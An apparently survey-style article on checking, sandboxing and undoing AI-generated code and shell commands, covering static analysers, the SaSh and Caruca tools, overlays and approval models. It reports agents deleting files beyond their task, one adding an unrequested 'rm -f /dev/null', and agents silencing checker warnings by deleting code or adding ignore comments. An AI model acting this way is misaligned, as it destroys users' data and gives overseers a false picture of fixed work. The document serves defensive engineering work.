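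In the C++ study, cppcheck flagged the models' programs and the human ones at similar rates. But among the programs that ran at least one test, 19% of the models' programs passed all their tests, compared with 75% of the human ones.

Generated code can become cleaner while becoming less correct. Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 240 programming problems with human solutions. SonarQube then found fewer severe issues in its code, but the model solved only 47% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 86% when it was given example solutions in the prompt instead of extra training. That comparison probably exaggerates the loss, since the examples appear to have been human solutions to the same problems.

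### Feeding warnings back to the model

Many coding agents run a checker, give its warnings to the model and ask for a repair. False alarms then do more harm, because the model may change correct code. When Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran Pyright on GPT-4's answers to one set of tasks, only 34% of the programs it flagged contained an error, and it flagged only 20% of the programs with errors.

In their repair experiment, another model, o3-mini, used Pyright's warnings to help repair GPT-4's faulty programs for a set of data-science tasks. The share of programs that ran without an error rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that gave correct results rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. The repairs mostly turned programs that crashed into programs that ran and gave wrong answers. Without any static tool, o3-mini did slightly better on both measures.

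A repair can also break something that worked. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, had models write Terraform files, which describe cloud servers and storage, and gave them a security checker's warnings to fix for up to five rounds. The best pass rate so far rose from 73% to 83%, but the actual rate fell from 83.4% in the fourth round to 82.6% in the fifth. Studies that report only the best result so far cannot show such a decline.

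In 3.3% of the runs, a repair clearly broke a security check that had passed before. A broader count gives 13.8%. The true rate is probably between the two, because the lower figure leaves out cases such as one of two storage areas losing its encryption, and the higher one includes cases where nothing got worse. Most breakages came with large rewrites. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after the third round, though they tested only two models, both from 2024.

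In *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026), repeated repair fixed many security faults, confirmed by tests, and rarely broke working features. Most of the remaining failures came from changing the wrong part of the code.

An agent can also make a warning go away without fixing anything, by deleting the code that caused it or adding a comment that tells the checker to ignore the line. Such comments are legitimate for false alarms, so *CodeCureAgent* (2025) classifies each warning as real or false before acting on it. But a wrong classification can hide a real fault from every later run of the checker. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), the checker also warned the agent whenever a newly added file disappeared. The author's company sells that checker. Without such a safeguard, someone has to read the changes to find out whether the agent fixed the fault or only removed the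 warning.

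## Checking shell scripts and pipelines before they run

Suppose someone asks a model for a script that archives all log files older than 30 days and then deletes the originals. A plausible answer has two lines:

```sh
find /logs -name '*.log' -mtime +30 | xargs tar czf old.tgz
find /logs -name '*.log' -mtime +30 | xargs rm
```

In the first line, `find` lists the old files, and the pipe symbol `|` passes the list to `xargs`, which adds the names to the end of the command `tar czf old.tgz` and runs it. `tar` then packs the files into the archive `old.tgz`. The second line builds the list again and passes it to `rm`. With 20 old log files, both lines work, and the archive contains all 20.

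### How the script loses files

Operating systems limit the length of a command, so `xargs` splits a long list into batches and runs the command once per batch. In the GNU version, which most Linux systems use, the default limit is usually 131,072 bytes, and `xargs --show-limits` reports the value for a particular machine. If there are 5,000 old log files and their paths average 60 bytes, the list takes up about 305,000 bytes, including one byte to mark the end of each path. That is 2.3 times the limit, so `xargs` runs `tar` three times:

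1. The first run packs about 2,150 files into `old.tgz`.
2. The second run packs the next 2,150. The `c` in `czf` means "create a new archive", so `tar` overwrites the first archive.
3. The third run packs the remaining 700 files and overwrites the archive again.

The second line of the script then deletes all 5,000 files. It also works in batches, but deleting files in three batches has the same result as deleting them all at once. About 4,300 of the deleted files are not in any archive. Every command succeeded, so the user sees no error message.

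Other versions of `xargs` have different limits, so the same script may work on one machine and lose files on another. `tar` can read the list of names itself, which avoids the batches. A safer script would also compare the archive with the list before deleting anything.

### Why shell scripts are hard to predict

The batches and the overwriting are described in the manuals of external commands, not in the script, so an analyser that reads only the script cannot account for them. Several features of the shell itself also make analysis harder.

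Before the shell runs a command, it rewrites the command's words in a process called expansion. It replaces variables with their values, `$(...)` with the output of the command inside it, and patterns such as `*.log` with the names of matching files. It also splits the results at spaces unless they are inside quotation marks. If the variable `X` contains `my path/`, then `rm $X` tries to delete `my` and `path/`, while `rm "$X"` tries to delete `my path/`. `xargs` separately splits its input at spaces, so a log file called `/logs/web server.log` would reach `tar` and `rm` as `/logs/web` and `server.log`. The script would then fail to archive the file and might delete a different file called `server.log` in the current folder.

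Each command also returns an exit code, which is zero if the command succeeded. By default, the shell carries on after a failure. If the disk fills up while `tar` is writing the archive, `tar` fails, and the shell still deletes the logs. Adding `set -e` to the top of the script makes the shell stop at most failures, including this one. But it would not have saved the 4,300 files, because all three runs of `tar` succeeded.

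A pipeline normally returns the exit code of its last command, which can hide earlier failures. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, give an example from a flawed repair of the Steam updater. The script checks which version of Linux it is running on with `lsb_release -a | grep '^desc' | cut -f 2`. The middle command should pick out the line that starts with "Description", but `grep` is case-sensitive, so it finds nothing and returns a failure code. The last command, `cut`, succeeds on empty input, so the pipeline returns a success code. The script then never adds the subfolder that was supposed to make its deletion command safe. The option `set -o pipefail` makes such a pipeline return a failure code, but the script still has to act on it.

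A script's behaviour also depends on the state of the file system. The log script runs `find` twice with `-mtime +30`, which ignores part-days and so selects files that are at least 31 days old. If the archive takes ten minutes to write, some files may reach that age before the second `find` runs, and `rm` would then delete them without a copy. Even with only 20 log files, running the script again a month later overwrites last month's archive, whose original files have already been deleted.

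### Matching patterns with ShellCheck

Lazarek and colleagues report that over 60% of popular shell repositories on GitHub use ShellCheck, the linter from the Steam example. It is fast and works without information about what will be on the machine, but it can only recognise patterns that somebody has thought of. When the Steam updater deleted users' files in 2015, ShellCheck had no rule for that kind of deletion. Its developers added one afterwards, and another after an installer for Nvidia graphics drivers deleted the system folder `/usr`.

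For the original Steam script, ShellCheck suggests writing `"${STEAMROOT:?}"`, which stops the script with an error if the variable is empty. The advice is good, but the tool cannot recognise other repairs. Lazarek and colleagues (2025) show two attempted repairs that differ by one character. The first runs the deletion only if the folder is not `/`. The second has `=` in place of `!=`, so it runs the deletion only if the folder is `/`. ShellCheck 0.10.0 did not detect that the first was safe or that the second was certain to be wrong.

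A ShellCheck rule also applies to the log script. It warns that piping `find` into `xargs` mishandles unusual file names, such as those with spaces, and suggests either separating the names with null characters or using `find`'s `-exec ... +` option. Both fix the file name problem. But `-exec ... +`, like `xargs`, splits long lists into batches, so a model could follow the advice and remove the warning, and the script would still lose the 4,300 files.

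### Simulating the Steam updater

To find faults that do not match a fixed pattern, Lazarek and colleagues built SaSh, which applies symbolic execution to shell scripts and keeps track of what each command would do to the files. The relevant lines of the Steam updater are:

```sh
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
# ... 342 more lines ...
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

`$0` is the script's name as the user typed it, and `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it. This turns `/opt/steam/update.sh` into `/opt/steam`. `cd` changes to that folder and, if this succeeds, `echo` prints the folder's path, which becomes the value of `STEAMROOT`. If the user typed only `update.sh`, there is no slash to remove, and `cd` fails because `update.sh` is not a folder, which leaves `STEAMROOT` empty.

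SaSh finds the fault as follows:

1. It treats `${0%/*}` as unknown text, because the value depends on how the user starts the script.
2. The `&&` means that the next command runs only if `cd` succeeds, so SaSh follows both possibilities. If `cd` succeeds, `STEAMROOT` equals the path of the new folder. If it fails, `STEAMROOT` is empty.
3. At `rm -rf`, SaSh looks up its description of the command, which states that the given files and folders no longer exist after a successful run.
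4. SaSh requires that a script never delete a critical path, such as `/` or `/home`. Where `cd` failed, the script deletes `/*`, so it breaks this requirement, and SaSh warns about a deletion of `/*` due to an empty `STEAMROOT`.

Checking the full 450-line script took 4.8 seconds. When the researchers added a check that `STEAMROOT` is not empty, the warning disappeared.

### Looking only for faults that good conditions cannot prevent

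Almost any deletion command is dangerous on some machine, so a tool that warned about every possible disaster would warn about most uses of `rm`. Lazarek and colleagues avoid this with what they call optimistic symbolic execution.

COBALT, the tool from the previous section, used a solver to look for any input that causes a fault. SaSh instead uses a solver to check whether a given path through the script can be harmless, and warns only if it cannot. On the path where `cd` succeeds, `STEAMROOT` could be `/opt/steam`, whose contents the script is meant to delete, so SaSh gives no warning. On the path where `cd` fails, the script deletes from the root in every possible outcome, so SaSh warns.

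SaSh also assumes that each command either succeeds completely or fails completely, and considers failure only where the script tests for it, for example with `if` or `&&`. This keeps the number of cases manageable, since `rm a b c` alone could fail on any combination of the three files.

This approach misses some faults, so the analysis is not sound. If someone copies the updater into their home folder and starts it as `/home/ada/update.sh`, it will delete everything in `/home/ada`, even with the check for an empty variable. SaSh would give no warning, because the script is harmless in other folders. It would probably also miss the full-disk failure in the log script, which doesn't check whether `tar` succeeded.

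### Describing commands and text

SaSh represents each external command by a contract with separate postconditions for success and failure. For `rm -r`, the precondition is that the path is a folder or a file that something has already read, and the postcondition for success is that the path no longer exists. The read condition is a rough way to detect lost data. For example, `mv a x.txt; mv b x.txt` loses the contents of `a` because the second command overwrites `x.txt` before anything has read it.

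SaSh found a fault like the one in the log script this way. A user of a computing cluster had piped `find` into `xargs mv` to move many files to one destination. If the destination isn't an existing folder, `mv` gives each file the same name, so each one overwrites the last. SaSh treats `xargs` as a loop that runs its command three times. On the second run it finds that `mv` would overwrite a file that nothing has read, and it warns that data will be lost unless the destination is a folder.

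The same reasoning could catch the repeated `tar` runs if the contract for `tar czf` specifies that it replaces an existing archive. Lazarek and colleagues do not report testing this. The warning would also appear for a folder that never has more than 20 old log files, even though `xargs` would run `tar` only once there.

SaSh's contracts are handwritten and cover a limited number of commands. SaSh assumes that any other command has no effect, which is another reason it can miss faults. Its model of the file system records whether each path is a file, a folder or deleted, but not which folder contains which file. It may therefore miss the fault in a script that deletes a folder and then tries to read a file inside it.

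To model expansion, SaSh keeps only the known beginning and end of a piece of text and how many words it might split into. Apple's iTunes updater, which wiped users' drives in 2001, contained code similar to `rm $1/usr`, where `$1` is an input to the script. SaSh represents `$1/usr` as unknown text that ends in `/usr` and may become one or more words. This is enough to find the danger, because if the input ends in a space, `/usr` becomes a separate word and the command deletes the system folder.

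SaSh does not track the contents of files, so it would not help with the `grep '^desc'` fault. For that, the 2025 paper proposes describing the lines that each command can read and write. Every line from `lsb_release -a` starts with one of four labels, none of which begins with "desc", and `grep '^desc'` lets through only lines that do. An analyser could therefore tell before the script runs that the pipeline never produces any output.

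### Reaching the dangerous line in time

A long script has too many possible paths to simulate them all. The Steam updater has 83 explicit branches before the deletion. If each were an independent choice between two options, there would be about 10^25 paths.

SaSh starts with a quick, risk-directed search that follows only one side of each branch. It counts the destructive commands, such as `rm`, on each side and takes the side with more. It then uses the remaining time to explore the script more fully. It also merges paths that lead to the same state.

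SaSh's risk-directed search made the biggest difference on `debootstrap`, a script of about 500 lines that installs the Debian operating system. The fault involves a deletion near the end of the script and an assignment 276 lines earlier, separated by a loop with 20 branches that reads the user's options. SaSh found the fault in less than 30 seconds with the search, but did not find it within an hour without it.

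### How many faults SaSh finds

Lazarek and colleagues collected 61 real scripts with 116 documented faults, including those in the Steam, iTunes and Nvidia software. They ran SaSh and ShellCheck on the faulty scripts and the corrected versions. They also rewrote the code behind the 42 faults that ShellCheck found so that it looked different but behaved the same.

| Measure | SaSh | ShellCheck |
|---|---|---|
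| Documented faults found | 115 of 116 | 42 of 116 |
| Faults found after rewriting | 42 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Detected faults that still caused a warning after the fix | 0 of 115 | 7 of 42 |

SaSh found all 115 faults within a minute, 97 of them within one second. It found 111 without the risk-directed search and 97 without any of its optimisations.

The comparison favored ShellCheck in one respect, because the researchers counted any warning related to the fault, even if it did not describe the problem. But they made the rewritten versions to show how easily a pattern fails, so the result of 0 out of 42 does not estimate how often ShellCheck misses ordinary variations. Also, 18 of ShellCheck's 42 successes came from a single database backup script, whose author had marked comments with `//` instead of `#`.

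The 115 out of 116 probably overstates how well SaSh would do on other scripts, because the researchers decided what it should look for by reviewing the benchmark scripts. It looks for eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deleting a critical path or overwriting unread data. SaSh's results on open-source projects are more independent evidence. In the weeks before submitting the paper, the researchers used it to find 70 previously unknown faults in 44 projects, including PyTorch, Kubernetes and vLLM. They confirmed each fault by hand and reported it, and the projects had accepted 27 fixes by the time of writing. Many of the faults were unquoted paths that could make a deletion command remove more than intended.

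There is less evidence about how many false alarms SaSh raises. The test on corrected scripts shows only that SaSh stops warning about a known fault once somebody fixes it. The researchers also ran SaSh on 119 correct scripts but report only how long this took (under a minute for 110 of them). They do not say how many warnings they had to discard to find the 70 faults in the open-source projects.

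The one documented fault that SaSh missed was in another version of `debootstrap`. If a user gave the script a target folder and asked it only to print a list of packages, it printed the list and then deleted the folder. Scripts are often supposed to delete a folder that the user has named. The deletion was wrong here only because the user had asked for a list, and SaSh has no specification that rules out deletion in that case. Lazarek and colleagues could have made SaSh warn about every deletion of a user-supplied path, but this would have caused many false alarms.

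### Working out what commands do

Writing contracts by hand does not scale well, because there are thousands of commands, and many have dozens of options that change their behaviour. Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025), in *Caruca*, describe a tool that produces the contracts automatically. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the command's manual and lists its options and the kind of value each one takes.
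2. Caruca generates many combinations of options and starting states. For `rm`, the path might be a file, an empty folder, a folder with something in it, or missing. With up to four options at a time, this gives over 8.7 million combinations.
3. It runs each combination in a sandbox and records the command's requests to the operating system and the changes to files.
4. It turns these records into preconditions and postconditions.

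The model only describes how to call the command. Caruca determines the command's behaviour entirely by running it, so a model's error about what an option does cannot enter the contract directly. The model listed the options perfectly for 116 of 120 commands. Its mistakes on the other four were mostly missing options.

Lamprou and colleagues compared Caruca's results with hand-written descriptions of 60 commands, and Caruca was right for 59. The exception was `git`, which needs a folder with a particular structure that Caruca does not create. The comparison also exposed errors in the hand-written descriptions. According to one, a tool could split the input of `grep`, process the pieces separately and join the results. This is wrong for `grep -c`, which counts matching lines, because joining the results gives several partial counts instead of a total.

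Caruca also tests whether running a command separately on each file gives the same output as running it once on all of them. The output is the same for `cat`, which prints files one after another. Other tools use this information to speed up scripts by dividing the work between computers. The log script fails because `tar czf old.tgz` doesn't have this property. The same kind of test might therefore help find faults.

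The contracts cover only what Caruca tried. It does not vary the settings that commands read from their environment, or include links between files in its starting states. It also tries no more than four options at once, but this is less of a problem because 99.6% of 665,000 commands in scripts on GitHub used no more than two. Even with that limit, 24 of the 120 commands would each take more than a day to explore. Shseer, another analyser for shell scripts, used Caruca's contracts to find all 12 faults in its authors' test scripts.

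### Results on scripts written by models

SaSh's benchmark includes six short scripts or commands that Anthropic's Claude ran on users' computers. Two of them wiped a home folder, and another ran `rm -rf *` in the wrong directory after a `cd` failed. SaSh found all eight faults in the six cases. Users reported these cases because something had gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often models write such commands or how often SaSh would miss one.

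There is more data for ShellCheck. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BashCoder-R1*, gave models 952 tasks for Bash, the most common Linux shell, and 179 of these required a script of several lines. They ran ShellCheck on the results and tested whether the scripts did the task. They also trained their own model, BashCoder-R1, starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For the longer scripts, the results included:

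| Model | Scripts with ShellCheck findings, of those with valid syntax | Scripts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 66% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 87% | 91% |
| BashCoder-R1 | 16% | 94% |

The share of scripts with findings varies from 16% to 87%, but the models' test results are almost the same. One reason is that the findings include minor style issues. Another is that the tests seem lax. On the one-line tasks, Llama 3.2 1B passed 89.9% of the tests, although only 84.2% of its commands had valid syntax.

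Scripts with warnings were more likely to fail their tests, but most still passed. The published percentages imply that 105 of Claude's 179 scripts had valid syntax and no findings, and that 101 of these (96%) passed. Of the other 74, 62 passed (84%). The study has no human-written scripts for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is from 2025, so newer models may do better.

In BashCoder-R1's last stage of training, half of the reward was for producing a script with no ShellCheck findings. The rest was for valid syntax and for explaining the script in the required format. No part of the reward was for doing the task. A clean ShellCheck result is therefore weaker evidence that a script is sound when it comes from BashCoder-R1 than when it comes from another model. The rewritten Steam script shows that a change can stop code from matching a pattern and leave it just as dangerous. Training against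 a linter may reward such a change as much as a real improvement. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ShellCheck cannot detect problems that appear only at runtime, such as two programs using the same file at once.

### Judging whether two commands are equivalent

Another way to evaluate a generated command is to compare it with a reference command known to be correct. This is difficult because two commands can look completely different but do the same thing, or differ by one letter and do different things.

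*LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods of judging whether two commands are equivalent, using 300 equivalent pairs and 300 non-equivalent pairs. The existing benchmark InterCode runs both commands in identical containers (isolated environments with their own files), then compares the changes to files and measures how similar the printed text is. This works badly when two commands give the same information in different forms. For example, `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` both print the disk usage of the current folder, but the second uses more readable units. The researchers therefore had a language model compare the printed results, taking the request into account.

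| Method | Correct judgements | Equivalent pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reads the commands without running them | 76% | 51% |
| Run both commands, compare output by shared words | 82% | 65% |
| Run both commands, GPT-4 compares output | 95% | 91% |

When GPT-4 compared commands without running them, it hardly ever called two commands equivalent when they weren't, but it missed about half of the equivalent pairs. Showing it the commands' output fixed most of these errors.

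The 95% applies only to non-equivalent commands that are easy to tell apart, because Westenfelder and colleagues paired each command with one written for an unrelated task. They did not test near misses, such as the two commands for deleting log files that differ only in how they treat subfolders and hidden files. Running a command also shows what it does from only one starting state. For example, in a folder with 20 old files, the log script from the beginning of this section would look equivalent to a correct one.

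Reference commands can be wrong too. The researchers checked InterCode's 224 pairs of requests and commands by hand and found that 102 had at least one error and another 11 were duplicates. In some pairs the command did not carry out the request, and in others the container lacked a file that the command needed. Correcting the collection and extending it to 300 requests took over 100 hours.

During these tests, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to remove all empty folders inside `/system/temp`. It wrote a suitable `find` command but then added an unrequested `rm -f /dev/null`. Programs discard output by sending it to `/dev/null`, and deleting that file damaged the container. The benchmark automatically replaced the container, but the command could have damaged a user's own system.

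## Running generated commands in a sandbox and undoing their effects

When Llama 3.1 8B deleted `/dev/null`, the damage stayed inside a container that the benchmark could replace. A sandbox can limit what a wrong command damages, and it can show what the command did so that someone can keep or discard the result. Many sandboxes do only one of these. For example, a coding agent may stop a script from writing outside the project folder without listing what the script changed inside it. A tool that lists every changed file may still let the script contact any server.

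### Layers of isolation

Without a sandbox, a command that an agent runs has the same permissions as the user who started the agent. Most sandboxes combine a few mechanisms to limit what a command can do. One is a namespace, which gives a program its own view of part of the system, such as its files or network connections. A container combines several namespaces with a separate set of files.

| Mechanism | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
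|---|---|---|
| User permissions | Which files an account can read or change | Everything that belongs to the account, usually including all of the user's documents |
| Namespaces and containers | Which files, processes and network connections a program can see | Any folder the user shares with the container; faults in the operating system's kernel, which the container and the host both use |
| System-call filters | Which kinds of request a program can make to the operating system | Harmful uses of a permitted request, such as deleting the wrong file |
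| Virtual machines | Access to the host, because the program runs on a simulated computer with its own operating system | Any files, passwords and connections that the user gives the virtual machine |
| Network rules | Which servers a program can contact | Damage to local files; data sent to a permitted server |

Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs to restrict access to both files and the network. Without network restrictions, a program could send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. Without file restrictions, it could escape the sandbox and reach the network. A sandbox's protection also depends on its settings. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that misconfigured test environments had let their agents reach real systems.

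### What coding agents enable by default

OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands have no network access and can write only to the workspace, which is the current folder and temporary folders. Even there, the `.git` folder, which holds the project's history, is read-only. Codex asks the user before running a command that needs the network or has to write outside the workspace. On Linux, it enforces these limits with namespaces and a system-call filter.

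In Anthropic's Claude Code, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Once it is on, commands can write to the working folder and a temporary folder, and by default Claude Code asks before a command contacts a new domain. Anthropic's documentation lists several gaps, including that the sandbox covers shell commands but not Claude's own tools for editing files. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed a setting. The documentation therefore suggests testing the sandbox by asking Claude to create a file in the home folder and seeing whether this fails.

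Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared sandboxing in six coding agents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Codex and Cursor had a sandbox on by default; Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot offered one as an option; and OpenCode had none.

A sandbox also blocks legitimate commands, so agents often offer to run a failed command again without it. Suppose an agent in a project folder runs the log-archiving script on 5,000 files. The sandbox lets `tar` write its incomplete archive to the project folder but stops `rm` from deleting anything in `/logs`. If the user then agrees to run the script outside the sandbox, the user loses about 4,300 files. In Claude Code, an existing rule that allows a command also approves running it again outside the sandbox, so the user may not be asked. Users can turn this retry off.

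### Reports of deleted files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` but didn't quote the name. The shell replaces an unquoted `~` with the path of the user's home folder, so the command deleted that folder. In another, a Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

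A sandbox that allowed writing only in the project folder would have stopped the first deletion but not the second. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 42% involved harm outside the project, so restricting writes to the project would still allow the harm in more than half of the cases. Among reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described a loss that was at least partly permanent. People rarely report that an agent deleted the right files, so the collection does not measure how often deletions go wrong.

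### Trying a command on an overlay

Protecting files inside the project requires a way to run a command without changing them yet. An overlay file system does this by placing an empty, writable layer on top of the existing files. *try*, a command-line tool for Linux, uses one. Someone who has saved the log-archiving script as `archive.sh` can type `try sh archive.sh`, and the tool proceeds as follows:

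1. It creates a namespace in which the script sees the real files through the overlay.
2. When the script reads an unchanged file, the contents come from the real file system. When it writes to a file, the new version goes into the layer. When it deletes a file, the layer records that the file is gone, but the real file stays where it is.
3. After the script ends, `try` lists the files that it added, changed or deleted.
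4. The user either commits the changes, which applies them to the real files, or discards the layer.

The tool does not restrict the network, and its developers warn against using it for commands that the user doesn't already trust.

*ShellVis* uses the same technique to show the effects of each line of a script while the user is still writing it. In its example, a user wants to sort photos into folders by year but forgets to create the folders. The `mv` command then renames each photo to a year, such as `2019`, and a second photo from that year would overwrite the first. The user sees this next to the faulty line and adds a command to create the folder, without losing any photos. Seven people with one to 20 years of shell experience tried the tool, and all found it helpful. The study did not measure whether they made fewer mistakes.

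Overlays have drawbacks. Gyawali and colleagues point out that other programs can't see the changes until the user commits them, and that the changes can't be undone after that. If a script changes a web server's settings, for example, the running server will keep using the old ones during the trial. Some changes to the operating system's own settings also have no effect on an overlay. If every command gets its own layer, the system may have to search many layers to find a file.

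### Applying changes and keeping the old versions

Gyawali and colleagues propose an inverse overlay for NaSh, their design for a shell that takes requests in ordinary language. A command changes the real files immediately, and the system saves the old versions in a separate layer. Committing deletes the old versions, and undoing restores them. If somebody noticed a week later that the log archive was incomplete, they could restore the deleted logs without undoing everything they had done since. Other programs would see every change immediately, and a long history of changes would not slow down ordinary file access.

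Keeping deleted files until the user commits takes up disk space. It also gives less protection than an ordinary overlay, because a running program may read a damaged file before anybody restores it.

Undoing a command can also damage work done after it. NaSh would give each file a version number so that it could warn the user if another command had since changed the same file. It would be harder to detect that a program installed today needs a package installed yesterday and would break if the package were removed. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) tested a similar problem in Git, the standard tool for recording a project's history. An agent made a commit (an entry in that history), and a colleague then added another. Git's usual command for undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this.

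NaSh is a proposed design with no reported implementation or measurements. Some working agents keep old versions, but without an inverse overlay. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes OpenDev (2026), which saves a file's contents before its own editing tools change the file. This doesn't cover changes made by shell commands, so OpenDev also takes a snapshot of the project at each step that modifies files. *AgentRewind* (2026) also restores earlier snapshots, but it doesn't restore empty folders or most file permissions, and it can't undo changes to the Git history if the repository is the workspace's top folder.

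Zhong and colleagues instead improved the ordinary overlay. Their file system, YoloFS, holds back changes until the user commits them, and saves a snapshot after each command so that the agent can undo its own mistakes. It keeps one current view of the files and a separate record of earlier states, so snapshots don't slow down file access. The same feature built from Linux's standard overlay failed after about 50 snapshots. In a test of repeatedly editing and building the Linux kernel, the standard overlay was 18% slower than YoloFS. YoloFS was about as fast as an ordinary file system, apart from the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files. The system's own developers ran these tests, but the results suggest that trial runs don't have to slow down file access. Programs outside YoloFS still can't see the changes before the commit.

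### What an effect summary shows

For the log-archiving script with 5,000 old files, a summary would list one new file, `old.tgz`, and 5,000 deletions. If a space in a file name had made the script delete an unrelated file, the summary would list that deletion too. If last month's archive was still there, the summary would list `old.tgz` as changed, so the user could notice that the script had overwritten it.

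The summary would not show that the archive contains only 700 files, because it compares the files before and after the run, and both earlier versions of the archive were gone by the end. The user would have to check the archive itself, for example with `tar tzf old.tgz | wc -l`, which counts its entries. On an overlay, the user can do this before the real logs are affected. But a trial with only 20 old log files would not reveal the problem.

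A reviewer also has to know which effects to expect. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged the project, and showed it the file changes after each command. Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In one of the other three, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. Claude Code noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. The user could still have rejected this change before committing.

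### Letting a second model judge the effects

Someone who runs hundreds of commands a day won't read a summary of each one's effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, which has a separate model read the summaries instead. Caper saves a copy of the agent's container, runs the command with the network off, and holds back the output. The model then compares a short summary of the effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the agent receives the output and continues from the changed files. If not, Caper restores the container and tells the agent why the command was rejected.

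The command `make clean && make` shows why it helps to observe a command's effects in a sandbox. `make` follows instructions in a project file called a Makefile. Depending on those instructions, `make clean` might delete only files that `make` can rebuild, or it might delete the source code. A model given only the command can't predict which will happen.

To test this, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool that the user had asked the agent to run would also delete or overwrite a file it shouldn't. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

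| What the approving model sees | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no approval step) | 71.6% | – |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects that a model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented about as much harm as observing them (a difference of only four tasks), but observing them led to far fewer false alarms. With a weaker approving model, the report again cut false alarms, from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm did not fall (33.3% with the report, 25.5% without). Observed effects therefore make a model less likely to block harmless commands, but recognising harmful ones still depends on the model's judgement.

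On SABER, an existing set of 682 tasks with a wider range of dangers, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper and 19.7% without approval. But the agent also safely completed fewer tasks with Caper, 48.6% compared with 57.4%, because it refused or paused more often. The researchers ran each task only once, and neither set included an attacker who tried to detect the sandbox. A malicious tool could behave well during the trial and do its damage later.

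### Dry runs and plans

Some commands can describe their effects without carrying them out. `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete, and `rsync --dry-run` lists the files it would copy. For other commands, a user can put `echo` in front to print the command instead of running it:

```sh
find /logs -name '*.log' -mtime +30 | xargs echo tar czf old.tgz
```

With 5,000 old files, this prints three long lines, each starting with `tar czf old.tgz`. Someone who knows that `tar czf` replaces an existing archive can see the fault here, although the effect summary doesn't show it. But the dry run doesn't reveal the problem with spaces, because `echo` prints the two halves of `/logs/web server.log` with a space between them, so the output looks correct.

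A dry run can also differ from the real run because it skips earlier steps. If a script creates a folder and then moves files into it, a dry run of the second step may report that the folder doesn't exist. The files may also change between the dry run and the real one. An option that should only print information can also cause damage, as in the `debootstrap` fault that SaSh missed.

Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers, separates planning changes from making them. `terraform plan` lists what it would create, change or delete, and the user can save this plan and have `terraform apply` carry it out. Terraform rejects a saved plan if its own record of the servers has changed since the plan was made. Some problems still appear only when it applies the plan, for example if the cloud provider refuses to create another server.

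Committing a trial run means keeping the changes the user has already seen instead of running the command again. But the trial may have gone differently from a normal run, for example because the sandbox blocked a download. Another program may also have changed the real files while the user was reading the summary.

### Effects that cannot be undone

Restoring files does not undo a sent email, a payment or a leaked password. Database changes may also be impossible to undo. In *Can You Undo It?*, a database tool made each update permanent before returning a result, so the usual rollback command could not reverse it.

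The simplest protection is to block such effects until somebody approves them. NaSh would block network access and interaction with other programs unless the user allowed them for a particular command. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the shell can't read a request once a program has sent it. Gyawali and colleagues therefore suggest allowing requests only through known tools such as `curl`, so that the shell can read the address and data beforehand.

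Asking users to approve commands works only if they read the permission prompts. According to Wu and colleagues, Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's prompts. Most of those commands may be harmless, so the high rate doesn't show that users are careless, but a person who approves nearly everything may miss a harmful command. The prompts can also be uninformative, since a user who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever that file contains.

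A system can ask the user fewer questions by batching them. When a script reached its first network request, NaSh would set that request aside and run everything that doesn't depend on the answer, asking the user only when nothing else could continue. Gyawali and colleagues expect this to combine four requests in a data-analysis script into one question, but they haven't tested it. Liargkovas, Jin and colleagues (2026) built *hS*, which runs the commands of a shell script out of order, keeps file changes that don't conflict, and blocks network access during these early runs. They built it for speed, and it ran scripts up to 9.3 times as fast as Bash. It shows that the reordering is feasible, but not that users would make better decisions about a batch of requests.

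Another approach is to ask the user about files instead of commands. YoloFS can pause a command when it tries to open a private file, such as an SSH key, and ask the user whether to allow access. In 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 approvals per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. Codex with its ordinary sandbox also needed 0.4.

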